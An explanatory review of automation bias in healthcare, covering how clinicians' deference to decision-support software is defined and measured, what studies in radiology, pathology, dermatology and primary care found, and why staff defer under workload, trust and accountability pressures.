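# Automation bias in care settings and the part played by customer-service scripts

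## What is automation bias, and where does it arise in care?

Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated advice without checking it enough and to discount evidence against it. In care, the advice may be a line of text above a heart tracing, a mark on a mammogram, a suggested dose or a risk score in a patient's record. It comes from decision support tools, which produce recommendations, scores or predictions but leave the formal decision to a person. Hospitals keep a person in that role partly to catch the software's mistakes, and someone who has stopped checking will catch few of them.

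Most of the clinical evidence on automation bias comes from images, tracings and prescriptions. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, points to radiologists who misclassified mammograms after a wrong suggestion, clinicians who accepted a computer's mistaken finding of an irregular heartbeat, and prescribers who made more errors when the alerts were wrong. Software also advises the people who staff telephone triage lines, decide what insurers will pay for, and plan home visits, and those people are responsible for the result. Patients and relatives receive the output too, usually second-hand. Generative models may add to the problem, because fluent, assured text can convey more confidence than the content deserves. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, calls this plausible but found no study that tested it directly.

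Researchers sort the resulting mistakes by what the machine did. A commission error is acting on wrong machine advice, such as when a doctor prescribes the antibiotic on the screen although the notes record an allergy to it. An omission error is missing a problem because the machine did not flag it, such as when a doctor overlooks a dangerous combination of drugs because no alert appeared. Neither error proves bias by itself. A nurse who follows a wrong recommendation that they had no way to check has made a commission error but has not neglected any evidence.

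People also lose out when they reject good advice from a machine, so the aim is appropriate reliance, which means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments on the subject and cite a definition under which a person must be able to tell correct advice from incorrect and act on the difference. A care worker may recognise incorrect advice but not be free to reject it. It therefore helps to have a neutral word, "deference", for following the machine's recommendation for any reason.

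### Complacency and anchoring

Complacency is too little monitoring of a system that usually works. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* says it typically occurs when the tool has been reliable so far, the clinician is handling several tasks, and the shift is nearly over. Automation bias can occur without these conditions or any lapse in monitoring. A doctor can examine both the advice and the evidence against it, and still give the advice more weight.

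Not everyone accepts the division between complacency and automation bias. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, noted that researchers had mostly studied the two separately, and proposed a single attention-based model for both. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, report that the field is still split, and they use the terms interchangeably. Alberdi and colleagues (2009) object to treating complacency as the default explanation, because many such errors may instead come from complicated reasoning under uncertainty. Keeping the terms apart is useful in care because a ward manager can improve a nurse's monitoring by relieving the nurse of competing tasks, without changing how much weight the nurse gives to a recommendation after reading it.

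Anchoring is being pulled towards a suggested value. It applies to quantities, and researchers often express it as the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a pathologist judges that 40% of the cells in a sample are tumour cells, the software suggests 20%, and the pathologist settles on 30%. The weight given to the software's suggestion is (30 − 40) ÷ (20 − 40), or 0.5. A weight of 0 would mean the pathologist kept the original estimate, and 1 would mean the pathologist fully adopted the software's. A weight of 0.5 is not necessarily a mistake, because averaging two independent and competent estimates is often sensible.

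Whether a pull like this also counts as automation bias can depend on the threshold used to score answers. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) had 28 pathology experts estimate tumour cells with and without AI. They scored an estimate as correct if it fell on the same side of 25% as the true figure, 25% being a threshold for one kind of genetic test. A pull from 45% to 35% would not change the score, but an equally large pull from 30% to 20% would turn a right answer into a wrong one if the true figure was above 25%.

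### From the cockpit to the clinic

The concept comes from aviation. In the 1990s, the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka studied how vigilance changed when computers took over part of the work of flying. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA on part of this work, describes an experiment in which 80 students flew simulated flights, some with an automated monitoring aid and some without. The experimenters told the students with the aid that it could fail but that the gauges were always accurate.

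The aid gave no prompt on six of the 100 events, and aided students missed 2.44 of these on average, compared with 0.18 for unaided students. On six other events the aid gave an instruction that the instruments contradicted, and the students followed it 3.92 times on average. The aided students still did better over all 100 events, with about 89 correct responses against 84, so the aid prevented more errors than it caused.

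Medicine took up the idea slowly. Goddard's doctoral thesis, *Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support* (2012), gathered 74 relevant studies from several fields, about 30 of them in healthcare. Few of the clinical studies had set out to look for the bias. The researchers wanted to know whether a tool improved diagnosis, and noticed along the way that some doctors had dropped their own correct answer for the computer's wrong one.

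### How researchers measure it

That observation led to the strictest measure in use. The researcher records a person's unaided judgement, shows them the advice, records their final judgement, and counts the correct judgements that became wrong after wrong advice. Goddard calls these reversals the clearest measure of automation bias. A simple count of wrong answers after wrong advice would include people who had made the same mistake before they saw the advice.

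The count still needs a denominator. Suppose a nurse assesses 40 cases and gets 30 right unaided. The software then gives wrong advice on 10 of those 30, and the nurse switches from the right answer to the wrong one in 4 of them.

| The 4 reversals as a share of | Cases | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| cases with a right first answer and wrong advice | 10 | 40% |
| all cases with a right first answer | 30 | 13% |
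| all cases | 40 | 10% |

All three figures are correct. The 40% is how often the nurse abandons a right answer when the software suggests a wrong one, and the 10% is how often that error occurs across all cases. A reader who sees one of these figures in a headline without its denominator cannot tell which rate it is.

Real studies differ in this way. Goddard gave 26 British GPs 20 prescribing cases each, with wrong advice on 30% of them, and counted 27 reversals. That is 5.2% of all 520 cases, 17.3% of the 156 with wrong advice, and about 10% of the 262 that the GPs first got right. The thesis does not give the number of cases with both a right first answer and wrong advice, but about half of all first answers were right and the wrong advice was distributed at random, so the rate among those cases was probably near one in three.

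Two studies can both report reversals as a share of all cases and still not be comparable, because that share also depends on how often the software was wrong. Rosbach and colleagues counted 38 reversals in 560 assessments, or 7%, which looks close to Goddard's 5.2%. But if the invented nurse's software gave wrong advice on 5 of the 30 cases, and the nurse followed wrong advice as readily as before, the rate over all cases would fall from 10% to 5%.

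Some researchers avoid this by reporting relative self-reliance. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines this as the share of cases in which the person held firm, out of those where the person was right and the advice was wrong. For the nurse it is 6 out of 10. Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which the person changed to the right answer, out of those where the person was wrong and the advice was right. Suppose the software was right on all 10 of the nurse's own mistakes and the nurse accepted 7 of those corrections. The nurse would then finish with 33 right answers instead of 30. Overall accuracy would correctly show an improvement, but it would not reveal the 4 new errors.

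Agreement with the machine is, on its own, weak evidence of automation bias. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that nobody can infer reliance from a case in which the person and the software started with the same answer. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) ran an AI assistant in every simulated consultation but showed its suggestions to the family doctors in only some. When the assistant was wrong, the doctor's leading diagnosis matched its error in about 56% of consultations where the suggestions were visible and about 39% where they were hidden. Most of the agreement would therefore have arisen anyway, and the study was too small to rule out chance for the rest.

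Counting reversals can also mislead. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, Yi, Chae and colleagues (2026) had clinicians read the same 100 ear images twice, three months apart, with AI the second time. In 46 readings, clinicians were right the first time and wrong the second, but in 33 of these the AI had given the right answer. The clinicians had judged those images differently on another day. Rosbach and colleagues counted only reversals towards wrong advice, which removes most of this noise. However, their two sessions were two weeks apart, so some of the 38 reversals may be changes of mind that the software did not cause.

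Omission errors need a different study design because there is no advice to accept or refuse. Researchers have to compare people who have the tool with people who do not, as Skitka did.

### One recommendation on its way to a family

Experiments usually study only the professional who receives the recommendation, but in care it is often passed on to other people. Suppose a hospital uses software to plan follow-up for patients with heart failure. The software calculates that a 78-year-old man has a low risk of readmission, and recommends a telephone call after 14 days instead of a nurse's visit within two days. On the fifth day, his daughter rings the hospital's contact centre because his ankles are swollen.

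| Person | What they can see | What they can change |
|---|---|---|
| Software team | Past patients' records, and error rates across the whole group | The inputs, the cut-off for "low risk" and the wording, for everyone at once |
| Ward nurse | The man on the day of discharge, his notes, the score and perhaps its main inputs | This man's plan, by an override with a written reason |
| Call handler | A category, a date and a script; the daughter's account by telephone | The date of the call, or a transfer to a nurse if the script allows it |
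| Daughter | Her father, every day; one sentence about "routine follow-up" | Whether to ring again, complain or take him to the emergency department |

The recommendation begins as a probability, becomes a category on the ward and a date at the contact centre, and reaches the daughter as a reassuring phrase. By then nothing shows that it was a prediction, or how uncertain it was. The daughter has the best information about the man's present state but the least power to change the plan.

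The usual measure of automation bias fits only the nurse. A researcher could ask the nurse for a judgement before the score appears, then count how often the nurse reverses it. The call handler is never asked for a clinical judgement, so has none to reverse. The daughter may not know that software was involved, and if she accepts the plan she is deferring to the hospital. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) includes organizations as well as individuals among those who favour a system's output despite contradictory information. This wider sense suits the case because a hospital that makes the category binding on its contact centre has decided to defer to the system on behalf of everyone who works there.

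### Believing the machine and having to comply

The nurse and the call handler may both go along with the recommendation for unlike reasons. The nurse may take the score to be a better guide than an impression formed at the bedside. The call handler may be convinced that the man needs a visit, and read out the script all the same because a departure from it would count as a fault in the next quality review. This is required compliance: following the machine because a rule, target or manager demands it, whatever one believes. (Engineers also use "compliance" for any response to an alarm, which is another matter.)

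Raees and Papangelis note in passing that a person may distrust a system and still have to rely on it. The kinds of experiment they reviewed leave little room for this, because they assume that the participant keeps the final decision. Findings about belief from such experiments therefore cannot be applied directly to a contact centre. The remedies differ too. Better training in the software's weaknesses might help the nurse, but it would only tell the call handler what they already think.

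The two look alike in the records because both result in the same entry. Telling them apart requires the person's private judgement, given before they see the advice or without consequences for them, and some knowledge of what would have happened to them if they had not followed the advice.

People can doubt a tool and still follow it without being compelled to. Four of Goddard's GPs said afterwards that the simulated tool was unreliable, yet all four had changed answers after seeing its advice. Two of them had gone from right to wrong, although no rule obliged them to. Skitka's students guessed that their aid was right about 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%, and still followed it when it contradicted gauges they knew to be accurate. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a 2026 simulation in breast imaging, trainees changed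 the patient's management to fit a wrong AI estimate in 19.4% of the cases they had classified correctly. A claim that compliance was required therefore has to identify the rule, target or instruction that required it.

Rules also differ in what they demand. *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* describes a hypothetical junior doctor in a busy emergency department who consults an AI system about a patient with chest pain, as the department's guideline requires. A guideline can require her to consult the system but leave her free to disagree with it. It can also allow disagreement only on terms that few people on a busy shift would accept, such as a written justification for every override and a monthly count sent to her manager.

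## How often do clinicians accept wrong advice from a machine?

Published rates range from under 2% to about 50%. Much of that spread comes from differences in how researchers set up their experiments and what they count. Participants in the experiments described here were free to reject the advice, so the results don't measure how often people comply when they are required to.

The best-known figures come from *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and gave each a BI-RADS category, a standard rating for breast images. They saw a suggested category for each mammogram and believed it came from a new AI product, but no such product existed. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust in the system, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right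 and 19.8% when it was wrong. The figures were 81.3% and 24.8% for moderately experienced radiologists, and 82.3% and 45.5% for very experienced ones.

*Augmentation or erosion?* accepts this as evidence that radiologists are susceptible to wrong advice, but not as an estimate of how often they follow it in routine screening. The pretend system was wrong far more often than systems in clinical use, and no patient depended on the readings. The percentages also come from different sets of images, one with right suggestions and one with wrong ones. If the 12 images with wrong suggestions were harder to read, the radiologists would have done worse on them even without the suggestions.

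### Advice that comes with the case

In the summer of 2025, Qazi, Ali and colleagues ran a randomized trial of language-model advice in Pakistan, reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate a model's output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations or ignore them. Half of the physicians received unaltered recommendations, while the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

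Physicians given unaltered advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given some faulty advice scored 73.3%. The first group's first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases, and the second group's in 76.1%. Those averages include three cases in which both groups had sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the second group's first-choice accuracy on the three cases with faulty advice was about 62%.

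The trial had no group working without ChatGPT, so some of the gap may reflect correct advice helping the first group rather than harm to the second. It also had no untrained group, so it shows that the course did not prevent the effect, but not whether the course reduced it.

Few of these experiments have included nurses. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) recruited 59 nurses and 9 physicians through an online panel and gave each 21 short cases, 11 of which came with a wrong AI recommendation. Participants accepted 374 of 748 wrong recommendations (50%) and about 84% of the correct ones, so they could evidently tell the two apart to some degree. They also gave the wrong recommendations lower trust ratings, by about 0.8 points on a seven-point scale.

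This was a pilot study, and nobody checked the participants' professional licences. Participants did not record their own diagnosis first, so the 50% includes cases in which they would have made the same mistake unaided.

Cusacovich and colleagues dealt with that problem in simulated consultations by also counting how often doctors made the same errors as the software assistant when they could not see its errors. The simulations were also closer to ordinary practice, because the assistant listened to a spoken consultation and updated its suggestions as the doctor asked questions. Thirteen family doctors held 260 consultations, and the assistant's main suggestion was wrong in 98 of them.

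After statistical adjustment, the doctors matched these errors 17 percentage points more often when they could see them. The 95% confidence interval ran from about −3 to 37, which includes no effect. One of the affiliations listed on the paper is Medsys AI, which makes the assistant.

### Judging first

Rates of accepting wrong advice can be much lower when clinicians commit to an answer before they see the software's. Küper and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, asked 223 dermatologists to rate 24 sets of skin lesion images on a slider from benign to malignant. The dermatologists then saw the AI's rating and could move the slider. They knew the AI was about 80% accurate, but not that it was wrong on five particular cases.

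The dermatologists made 1,115 judgements on those five cases, and their first answer was right in 569. After seeing the wrong advice, they reversed 82 of those 569 correct answers (14%). Those 82 reversals are 1.5% of all 5,352 judgements in the study. The 7% that Rosbach and colleagues found among pathology experts is also a share of all judgements, so it should be compared with the 1.5%, not the 14%.

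The dermatologists rarely changed their minds at all, rather than being especially good at spotting the AI's errors. When their first answer was wrong and the AI was right, they switched to the correct answer in only 139 of 1,384 cases (10%).

Having clinicians judge a case before they see the advice does not always keep the rate of accepting wrong advice low. *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights*, a 2021 pilot study, also used skin lesions and recorded decisions before and after the advice, but its participants were general practitioners (GPs). After wrong advice, their share of correct diagnoses fell by 24 percentage points and their share of correct management plans by 29, while their confidence rose. The dermatologists' accuracy on the five misclassified cases fell by only 7 points. The GPs were working outside their specialty and may have had less reason to trust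 their first answer, though the two studies also differ in other ways.

Rosbach and colleagues also tested time pressure by giving their experts a 10-second countdown on half of the images. The experts reversed their answers towards wrong advice in 19 of 280 assessments both with and without the countdown. The reversed answers were off by an average of 28 percentage points with the countdown and 19 without it. This difference is only suggestive, because there were few reversed answers in each group and they varied widely.

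The evidence is firmer that experts relied more on the software when hurried. Their average reliance, on a measure similar to the weight of advice, rose from 0.48 to 0.54. This could make errors larger without pushing more answers past the 25% threshold that separated right from wrong. A countdown also only partly reproduces the pressure of a pathologist's working day, which usually comes from the number of cases waiting.

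### Outcomes that contradict the software

A clinician's own first answer and the patients' outcomes can both be evidence against a machine's advice. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested whether physicians would learn from the outcomes.

In the first of two experiments, 105 physicians saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease, one after another. An AI had labelled 30 of them as highly sensitive to a new drug and 30 as having low sensitivity. For each patient, the physician decided whether to give the drug and then learned whether the patient had recovered. The labels were meaningless, since in both groups 70% of treated patients recovered, compared with 20% of untreated ones. The drug's true effectiveness was therefore 50 on the scale of 0 to 100 that the physicians used to rate it at the end. The second experiment, with 118 other physicians, was the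 same except that 70% of patients recovered with or without the drug, so its true effectiveness was 0.

| | Labelled highly sensitive | Labelled lowly sensitive | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: share of patients treated | 89% | 56% | |
| Experiment 1: judged effectiveness | 69.5 | 51.0 | 50 |
| Experiment 2: share of patients treated | 78% | 37% | |
| Experiment 2: judged effectiveness | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

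Physicians who followed the labels had less chance to discover that the labels were wrong. A physician who treated 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients left only about three of the 30 untreated, and so had little idea how many would have recovered without the drug. This explains less about the "lowly sensitive" patients in the second experiment. Physicians left about 19 of those 30 untreated and saw most of them recover, but still rated a useless drug 47 out of 100.

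The classification can account for only the gap of about 20 points between the two labels. People tend to overrate a useless treatment when most patients get better on their own, whether or not software is involved. The AI label was also probably not essential, since Vinas and colleagues had earlier found the same pattern among members of the public with a classification that they did not explicitly describe as AI-based. *Augmentation or erosion?* cites a similar result from 2021, when Gaube and colleagues gave physicians the same wrong advice, labelled as coming from either an AI system or a human expert. The advice reduced the physicians' accuracy by a similar amount either way.

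It was reasonable for the physicians to defer to the classifier at the start, because they knew nothing about the disease and nobody had told them whether the classifier was tested or experimental. Vinas and colleagues accept that they cannot fully separate bias from sensible deference. The effectiveness ratings are harder to defend than the treatment decisions, because the physicians gave them after seeing all 60 outcomes.

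### Cancers the software did not flag

These experiments mostly concern commission errors. The most direct recent evidence on omission errors is an eye-tracking study by Taib and colleagues (2026), which *Augmentation or erosion?* also appraises. Ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service read 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers that the AI missed, the readers detected a median of 71% unaided and 39% with the AI.

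That is a large loss from a missing mark on a screen. But the study had only ten readers, and the researchers deliberately included more AI errors than would occur in a screening service.

### Why the rates differ

| Study | Advice wrong on | Own answer first? | Result with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | 12 of 40 images | No | 20% to 46% of ratings correct, against about 80% with right advice |
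| Qazi and colleagues | 3 of 6 cases, in one group | No | First choice right in roughly 62%, against 90.5% with unaltered advice |
| Choudhury and colleagues | 11 of 21 cases | No | Accepted 50% |
| Cusacovich and colleagues | 98 of 260 consultations | No | Diagnosis matched the error in 57%, against 40% when it was hidden |
| Rosbach and colleagues | Large errors on about half of images | Yes, two weeks earlier | Right answers reversed in 7% of all assessments |
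| Küper and colleagues | 5 of 24 cases | Yes, just before | 14% of right answers reversed |

The first four studies differ from the last two partly because counts of reversals leave out mistakes that the clinicians would have made anyway. Another possible reason is that people are reluctant to change an answer they have just recorded. Comparing separate studies cannot show how much each reason contributes. Measuring that would require a trial that varies the order within one task, as some trials of interface design do.

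The tools in these experiments gave wrong advice in 20% to 50% of cases. Researchers need many errors to study, but a hospital probably wouldn't keep a tool that was wrong so often. A more realistic tool might give wrong advice in 20 of 1,000 cases, of which clinicians might have got 14 right unaided. At the dermatologists' reversal rate of 14%, clinicians would change about two of those 14 correct answers to wrong ones. At a rate of 50%, they would change seven.

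A rate measured when errors are frequent may not hold when they are rare. Clinicians who had seen the software fail only once in 50 cases would have good reason to check it less. But frequent errors do not necessarily make people more cautious. Choudhury's 68 participants learned after every case whether the recommendation had been correct. The first wrong recommendation followed four correct ones, and 28 participants accepted it. The average acceptance rate across all the wrong recommendations was higher. The cases differed, so this does not show that participants became less careful, but there is little sign that the feedback taught them to reject wrong advice.

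Differences in case difficulty can also distort the results. In Küper's study, the dermatologists' final answers were right 70% of the time when the advice was right and 44% when it was wrong, a gap of 26 points. But their first answers, given before they saw any advice, already differed by 16 points between the same two sets of cases. The researchers had chosen the misclassified cases at random, and those cases happened to be harder. *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* has the same problem. Its fictitious AI was wrong on three of 21 ear images, and participants were less accurate on those three even without it. Dratsch's experiment included no unaided readings, so nobody can correct its results for case difficulty.

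Clinicians also have less to check the advice against when a case is hard. In the simulated consultations, the assistant raised accuracy most on the hardest cases, but on the easiest quarter, doctors did about 8 points worse with it than without it. The analysis was exploratory, and the researchers ranked difficulty by the unaided doctors' results, which can exaggerate such a pattern.

Finally, none of these experiments put a real patient at risk. Küper's dermatologists were unpaid volunteers, and Choudhury's participants gained or lost points. Real consequences might make clinicians check more carefully, or make them more afraid of overruling a system that turns out to be right. Most of the experiments also gave participants little or no chance to order a test, ask a colleague or wait a day, as clinicians can at work. It is therefore hard to say whether the rates in ordinary care are higher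 or lower than those in the experiments.

### The 26% estimate

Articles on automation bias often state that wrong advice from decision support raises the risk of a wrong decision by 26%, but they cite different sources for the figure. Rosbach and colleagues credit it to a 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera, while others credit a 2012 review by Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt. The later review may have repeated the earlier one's figure. Rosbach and colleagues cite the 2012 review for a different finding, that clinicians changed right answers after wrong advice in 6% to 11% of cases.

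The 26% is best read as a relative increase, whichever review produced it. If clinicians make the wrong decision in 30% of cases unaided, a 26% increase takes them to about 38%, not 56%. The figure also comes from pooling older studies of tasks as different as reading heart tracings and giving drugs.

Newer results fall on both sides of the 26% figure. In the cases where the AI misled Küper's dermatologists, their wrong answers rose 14%, from 546 to 625. Dratsch's inexperienced radiologists made errors about four times as often with wrong suggestions as with right ones, though that comparison is with good advice rather than no advice. A single multiplier cannot describe both results, and it would be unwise to use 26% to predict a particular tool's effect in a particular clinic.

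### The effect of experience

Experience helped Dratsch's radiologists, but even the very experienced ones got more than half of the images wrong when the suggestion was wrong. In the pathology experiment, reliance on the AI fell by 0.06 on the scale of 0 to 1 with each step up in experience, a difference of 0.18 between experts with under five years in the field and those with over 15. Only two of the 28 experts had under five years.

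Wrong advice can be most harmful to people with the least knowledge. EndoAI (2026) reports an experiment with medical students who had not yet begun their main clinical rotations. The students diagnosed 21% of cases correctly without an AI explanation and 9% with a misleading one. They were more confident with an explanation than without one, whether or not the explanation was correct.

Kücking, Busch and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI recommendation correctness on diagnostic accuracy in clinical decision-making*, studied 1,338 decisions that 223 physicians and nurses made about images of wounds. The AI's advice influenced these decisions more than factors such as the clinician's own experience did. Liu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, report that accuracy was lower with wrong advice than without AI. They also cite an earlier study by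 the same group, in which juniors and non-specialists agreed with wrong advice more often.

Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, found that experience also affected the benefits. They gave 28 physicians, from recent trainees to consultant haematologists, five cases each. The physicians made a diagnosis, saw ten suggestions from a language model, and then read its reasoning. The output improved the diagnoses of the less experienced physicians but made no significant difference to those of the specialists. When the list omitted the correct diagnosis, performance often stayed the same or declined. Only the declines are evidence of harm, since a list without the correct diagnosis was unlikely to help.

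Clinicians can resist wrong advice without recognising that it is wrong. The more experienced dermatologists in Küper's study trusted the AI slightly less, and through that lower trust they were a little more likely to keep a right answer when the AI was wrong. They were also a little less likely to give up a wrong answer when the AI was right.

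## Why do doctors, nurses and care workers defer?

Workers defer for both psychological and job-related reasons. Kahn and colleagues sort the influences on automation bias into the user, the technical design and the organization. Laboratory studies are most useful for understanding the first two, because they leave out the workplace.

### Saving effort and running out of attention

A recommendation lets a busy person stop thinking about a problem. Psychologists describe people as "cognitive misers", who spend as little mental effort as a task allows, and Romeo and Conti list automation bias as one of the habits that result. A doctor who reads "low risk" may accept it instead of going through the notes. The habit persists even when checking is easy, as it was for Skitka's students, who had reliable gauges in view.

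Other people are willing to check but have too much else to watch, so they neglect whatever seems least likely to go wrong. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* that when manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention, both experts and novices become complacent, and simple practice does not prevent it.

Romeo and Conti cite an earlier review in which automation bias occurred even when people had a single task, and was more closely tied to mental load than to the number of tasks. A nurse with one complex patient may therefore be as prone to it as a nurse with six simple ones. Time pressure adds to the load, which is consistent with Rosbach and colleagues' finding that people relied more on automation when there was a countdown on the screen.

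### Trusting the machine more than oneself

People also defer because they think the machine is more accurate than they are, and often it is. According to Romeo and Conti, a system's reliability influences trust the most, and a first failure can damage that trust badly. People therefore tend to check a more accurate tool less closely. Suppose a hospital replaces software that is wrong in 100 of 1,000 cases with software that is wrong in 20, and staff go from accepting 30% of the wrong recommendations to accepting 60%. Accepted errors still fall from 30 to 12, but staff are twice as likely to accept each remaining error.

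Belief in the software's judgement explains commission errors better than omission errors. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), in *Accountability and automation bias*, traced omission errors to lapses in vigilance, and commission errors to both a failure to take in contrary information and a belief that the automated aid had better judgement. Persuading a doctor that the software is fallible might thus reduce commission errors without making the doctor any better at noticing what the software has missed.

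People are more likely to defer when they doubt themselves, just as they are when they trust the machine. Earlier reviews found that people who were sure of their own decision relied less on outside support. But self-confidence doesn't reliably prevent over-reliance. Romeo and Conti also describe research in which confident people who knew little about how AI works relied too much on systems that agreed with them. A doctor who is sure of a wrong diagnosis may resist a correction and welcome a confirmation, and become more certain each time.

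### What a check costs

Romeo and Conti report that people overtrust a system more when its output is harder to verify. A pharmacist can compare a suggested dose with a reference table in seconds. Checking a predicted risk of readmission may mean reading a week of notes, and even then the pharmacist would have no correct answer to compare it with.

A simple model brings these costs together. A worker who weighed them up would check a recommendation when

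chance of catching an error × loss avoided > time spent checking + chance of disagreeing × penalty for disagreeing

The penalty can be a form to fill in, an argument with a manager or a mark on a performance review. It helps to express everything in minutes of the worker's time. The loss is then the time the worker would give to prevent the error.

Suppose a nurse receives 40 recommendations a day and needs six minutes to check each one properly. Checking them all takes four hours, half of an eight-hour shift. If 2% of the recommendations are wrong and checking reveals three-quarters of the errors, the nurse catches 0.6 errors a day and spends 400 minutes checking for each one caught. The table adds a tool that is wrong ten times as often, and a case where the nurse can see the error without checking. For the table, suppose also that each override takes 20 minutes of paperwork and that the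 nurse disagrees only when the software is wrong.

| | Errors caught in a day | Checking time per error | Total with paperwork |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong in 2% of cases | 0.6 | 400 minutes | 420 minutes |
| Wrong in 20% of cases | 6 | 40 minutes | 60 minutes |
| Error already obvious | – | 0 minutes | 20 minutes |

When errors are rare, override paperwork adds little effort, because nearly all the effort goes into searching for errors. When errors are common, the paperwork increases the effort by half, and when the nurse has already seen the problem, it accounts for all of the effort. A penalty for overrides therefore places the greatest burden on staff who have the best reason to override.

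In the model, a nurse's authority affects how much loss a check can avoid. If the nurse cannot change the plan, a check prevents nothing, and even a ten-second check wastes time. A manager who later finds that the nurse had stopped checking might blame complacency, although the nurse had only stopped doing something pointless.

The model also measures loss from the worker's point of view. The patient bears most of the harm from a wrong recommendation, while the worker spends all the time on checking and bears the whole penalty. A conscientious nurse will give great weight to the patient's harm, but a hospital that relies on this is asking the nurse to do the extra checking during breaks and unpaid overtime.

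People do not do this calculation, so the model is more useful for judging a workplace than for predicting what a person will do. If the rota leaves too little time for anyone to check 40 cases, the hospital cannot reasonably count the nurse as a safeguard on all 40.

### Blame and accountability

A worker who wrongly overrules the software leaves a record of ignoring a warning. *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (Bernstein and colleagues, 2025) tested how outsiders judge this. US adults considered a fictional lawsuit against a radiologist who had missed a bleed in the brain. About 56% sided with the patient when the radiologist had used no AI, compared with 73% when an AI had flagged the bleed and the radiologist had still called the scan normal, and 50% when the AI had missed it too.

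Agreeing with the machine thus somewhat reduced the blame for the radiologist's mistake, and disagreeing with it increased the blame. However, the radiologist was wrong in every version, so the experiment did not test the blame a doctor might attract by following bad advice. It also measured laypeople's reactions, which would make doctors fear blame only if doctors expected them.

Software may also weaken a person's sense that the decision is theirs. Cummings, writing mainly about military systems in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, warned that this could erode accountability. The psychologists who first studied automation bias tried the obvious remedy of telling people that they would have to answer for the result.

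In *Accountability and automation bias*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick told some students doing a simulated flight task that they would have to justify their performance, and varied which aspect they would have to justify. Students who had to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer omission and commission errors. Having to justify their response time or how well they tracked a target, which was one part of the task, did not have this effect.

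Accountability worked less well as a remedy for professionals. In *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues put 25 airline pilots through simulated flights. Making some of them accountable for how they used the automation made no significant difference to their performance. Every pilot who received a false engine-fire warning shut the engine down, although the other instruments showed no fire. The pilots may have felt fully accountable already, since answering for a flight is part of their job.

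The researchers then compared the pilots by how accountable they said they felt. Those who felt more accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors. *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (Burdick, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) had also linked its results to whether people saw themselves as accountable. The comparison among pilots is weak evidence that making people feel accountable would help, because the researchers made it after the fact and careful pilots may be the ones who feel accountable.

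The student result may not hold on a ward. In a later thesis on accountability and automation, Wilkins notes that most research on accountability concerns people dealing with other people. The students also answered to an experimenter who wanted accurate decisions, whereas a nurse may answer to a manager who wants short calls or full adherence to a protocol. Staff at one US insurer's subsidiary, for example, had targets for staying close to an algorithm's prediction. Accountability of that kind could increase deference.

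Nurses on Kaiser Permanente's advice lines describe pressure of this sort. Seven current and former nurses told The Markup that managers routinely criticise those who spend more than 15 minutes on a call (*Nurses say technology is making their jobs and patient care worse*, republished by KVIA, 2026). Monitoring seems to be common in hospitals as well. *AI is making hospital nursing professionals feel watched* (Diaz, 2026) reports a survey in which 65% of hospital nursing professionals said their employer tracked their behaviour. Such tracking makes it easier for employers to penalise staff.

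Euronews (2025) reported that National Nurses United, the largest nurses' union in the United States, had helped to organise more than 20 demonstrations at hospitals. The union demanded, among other things, that nurses be protected from discipline if they disregard automated advice. This shows that the union takes the risk of discipline seriously, but it does not show how many nurses hospitals have disciplined for overriding such advice.

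### Losing the skill to disagree

People need skill to recognise bad advice, and they may lose it if a machine does the work for long enough. The most cited evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for growths. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres where doctors began using AI at the end of 2021 to highlight possible growths. They then did some examinations with the AI and some without it.

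The researchers compared only examinations done without AI, in the three months before the change and the three months after it. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients before the change (226 of 795) and 22.4% after it (145 of 648). The difference was 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

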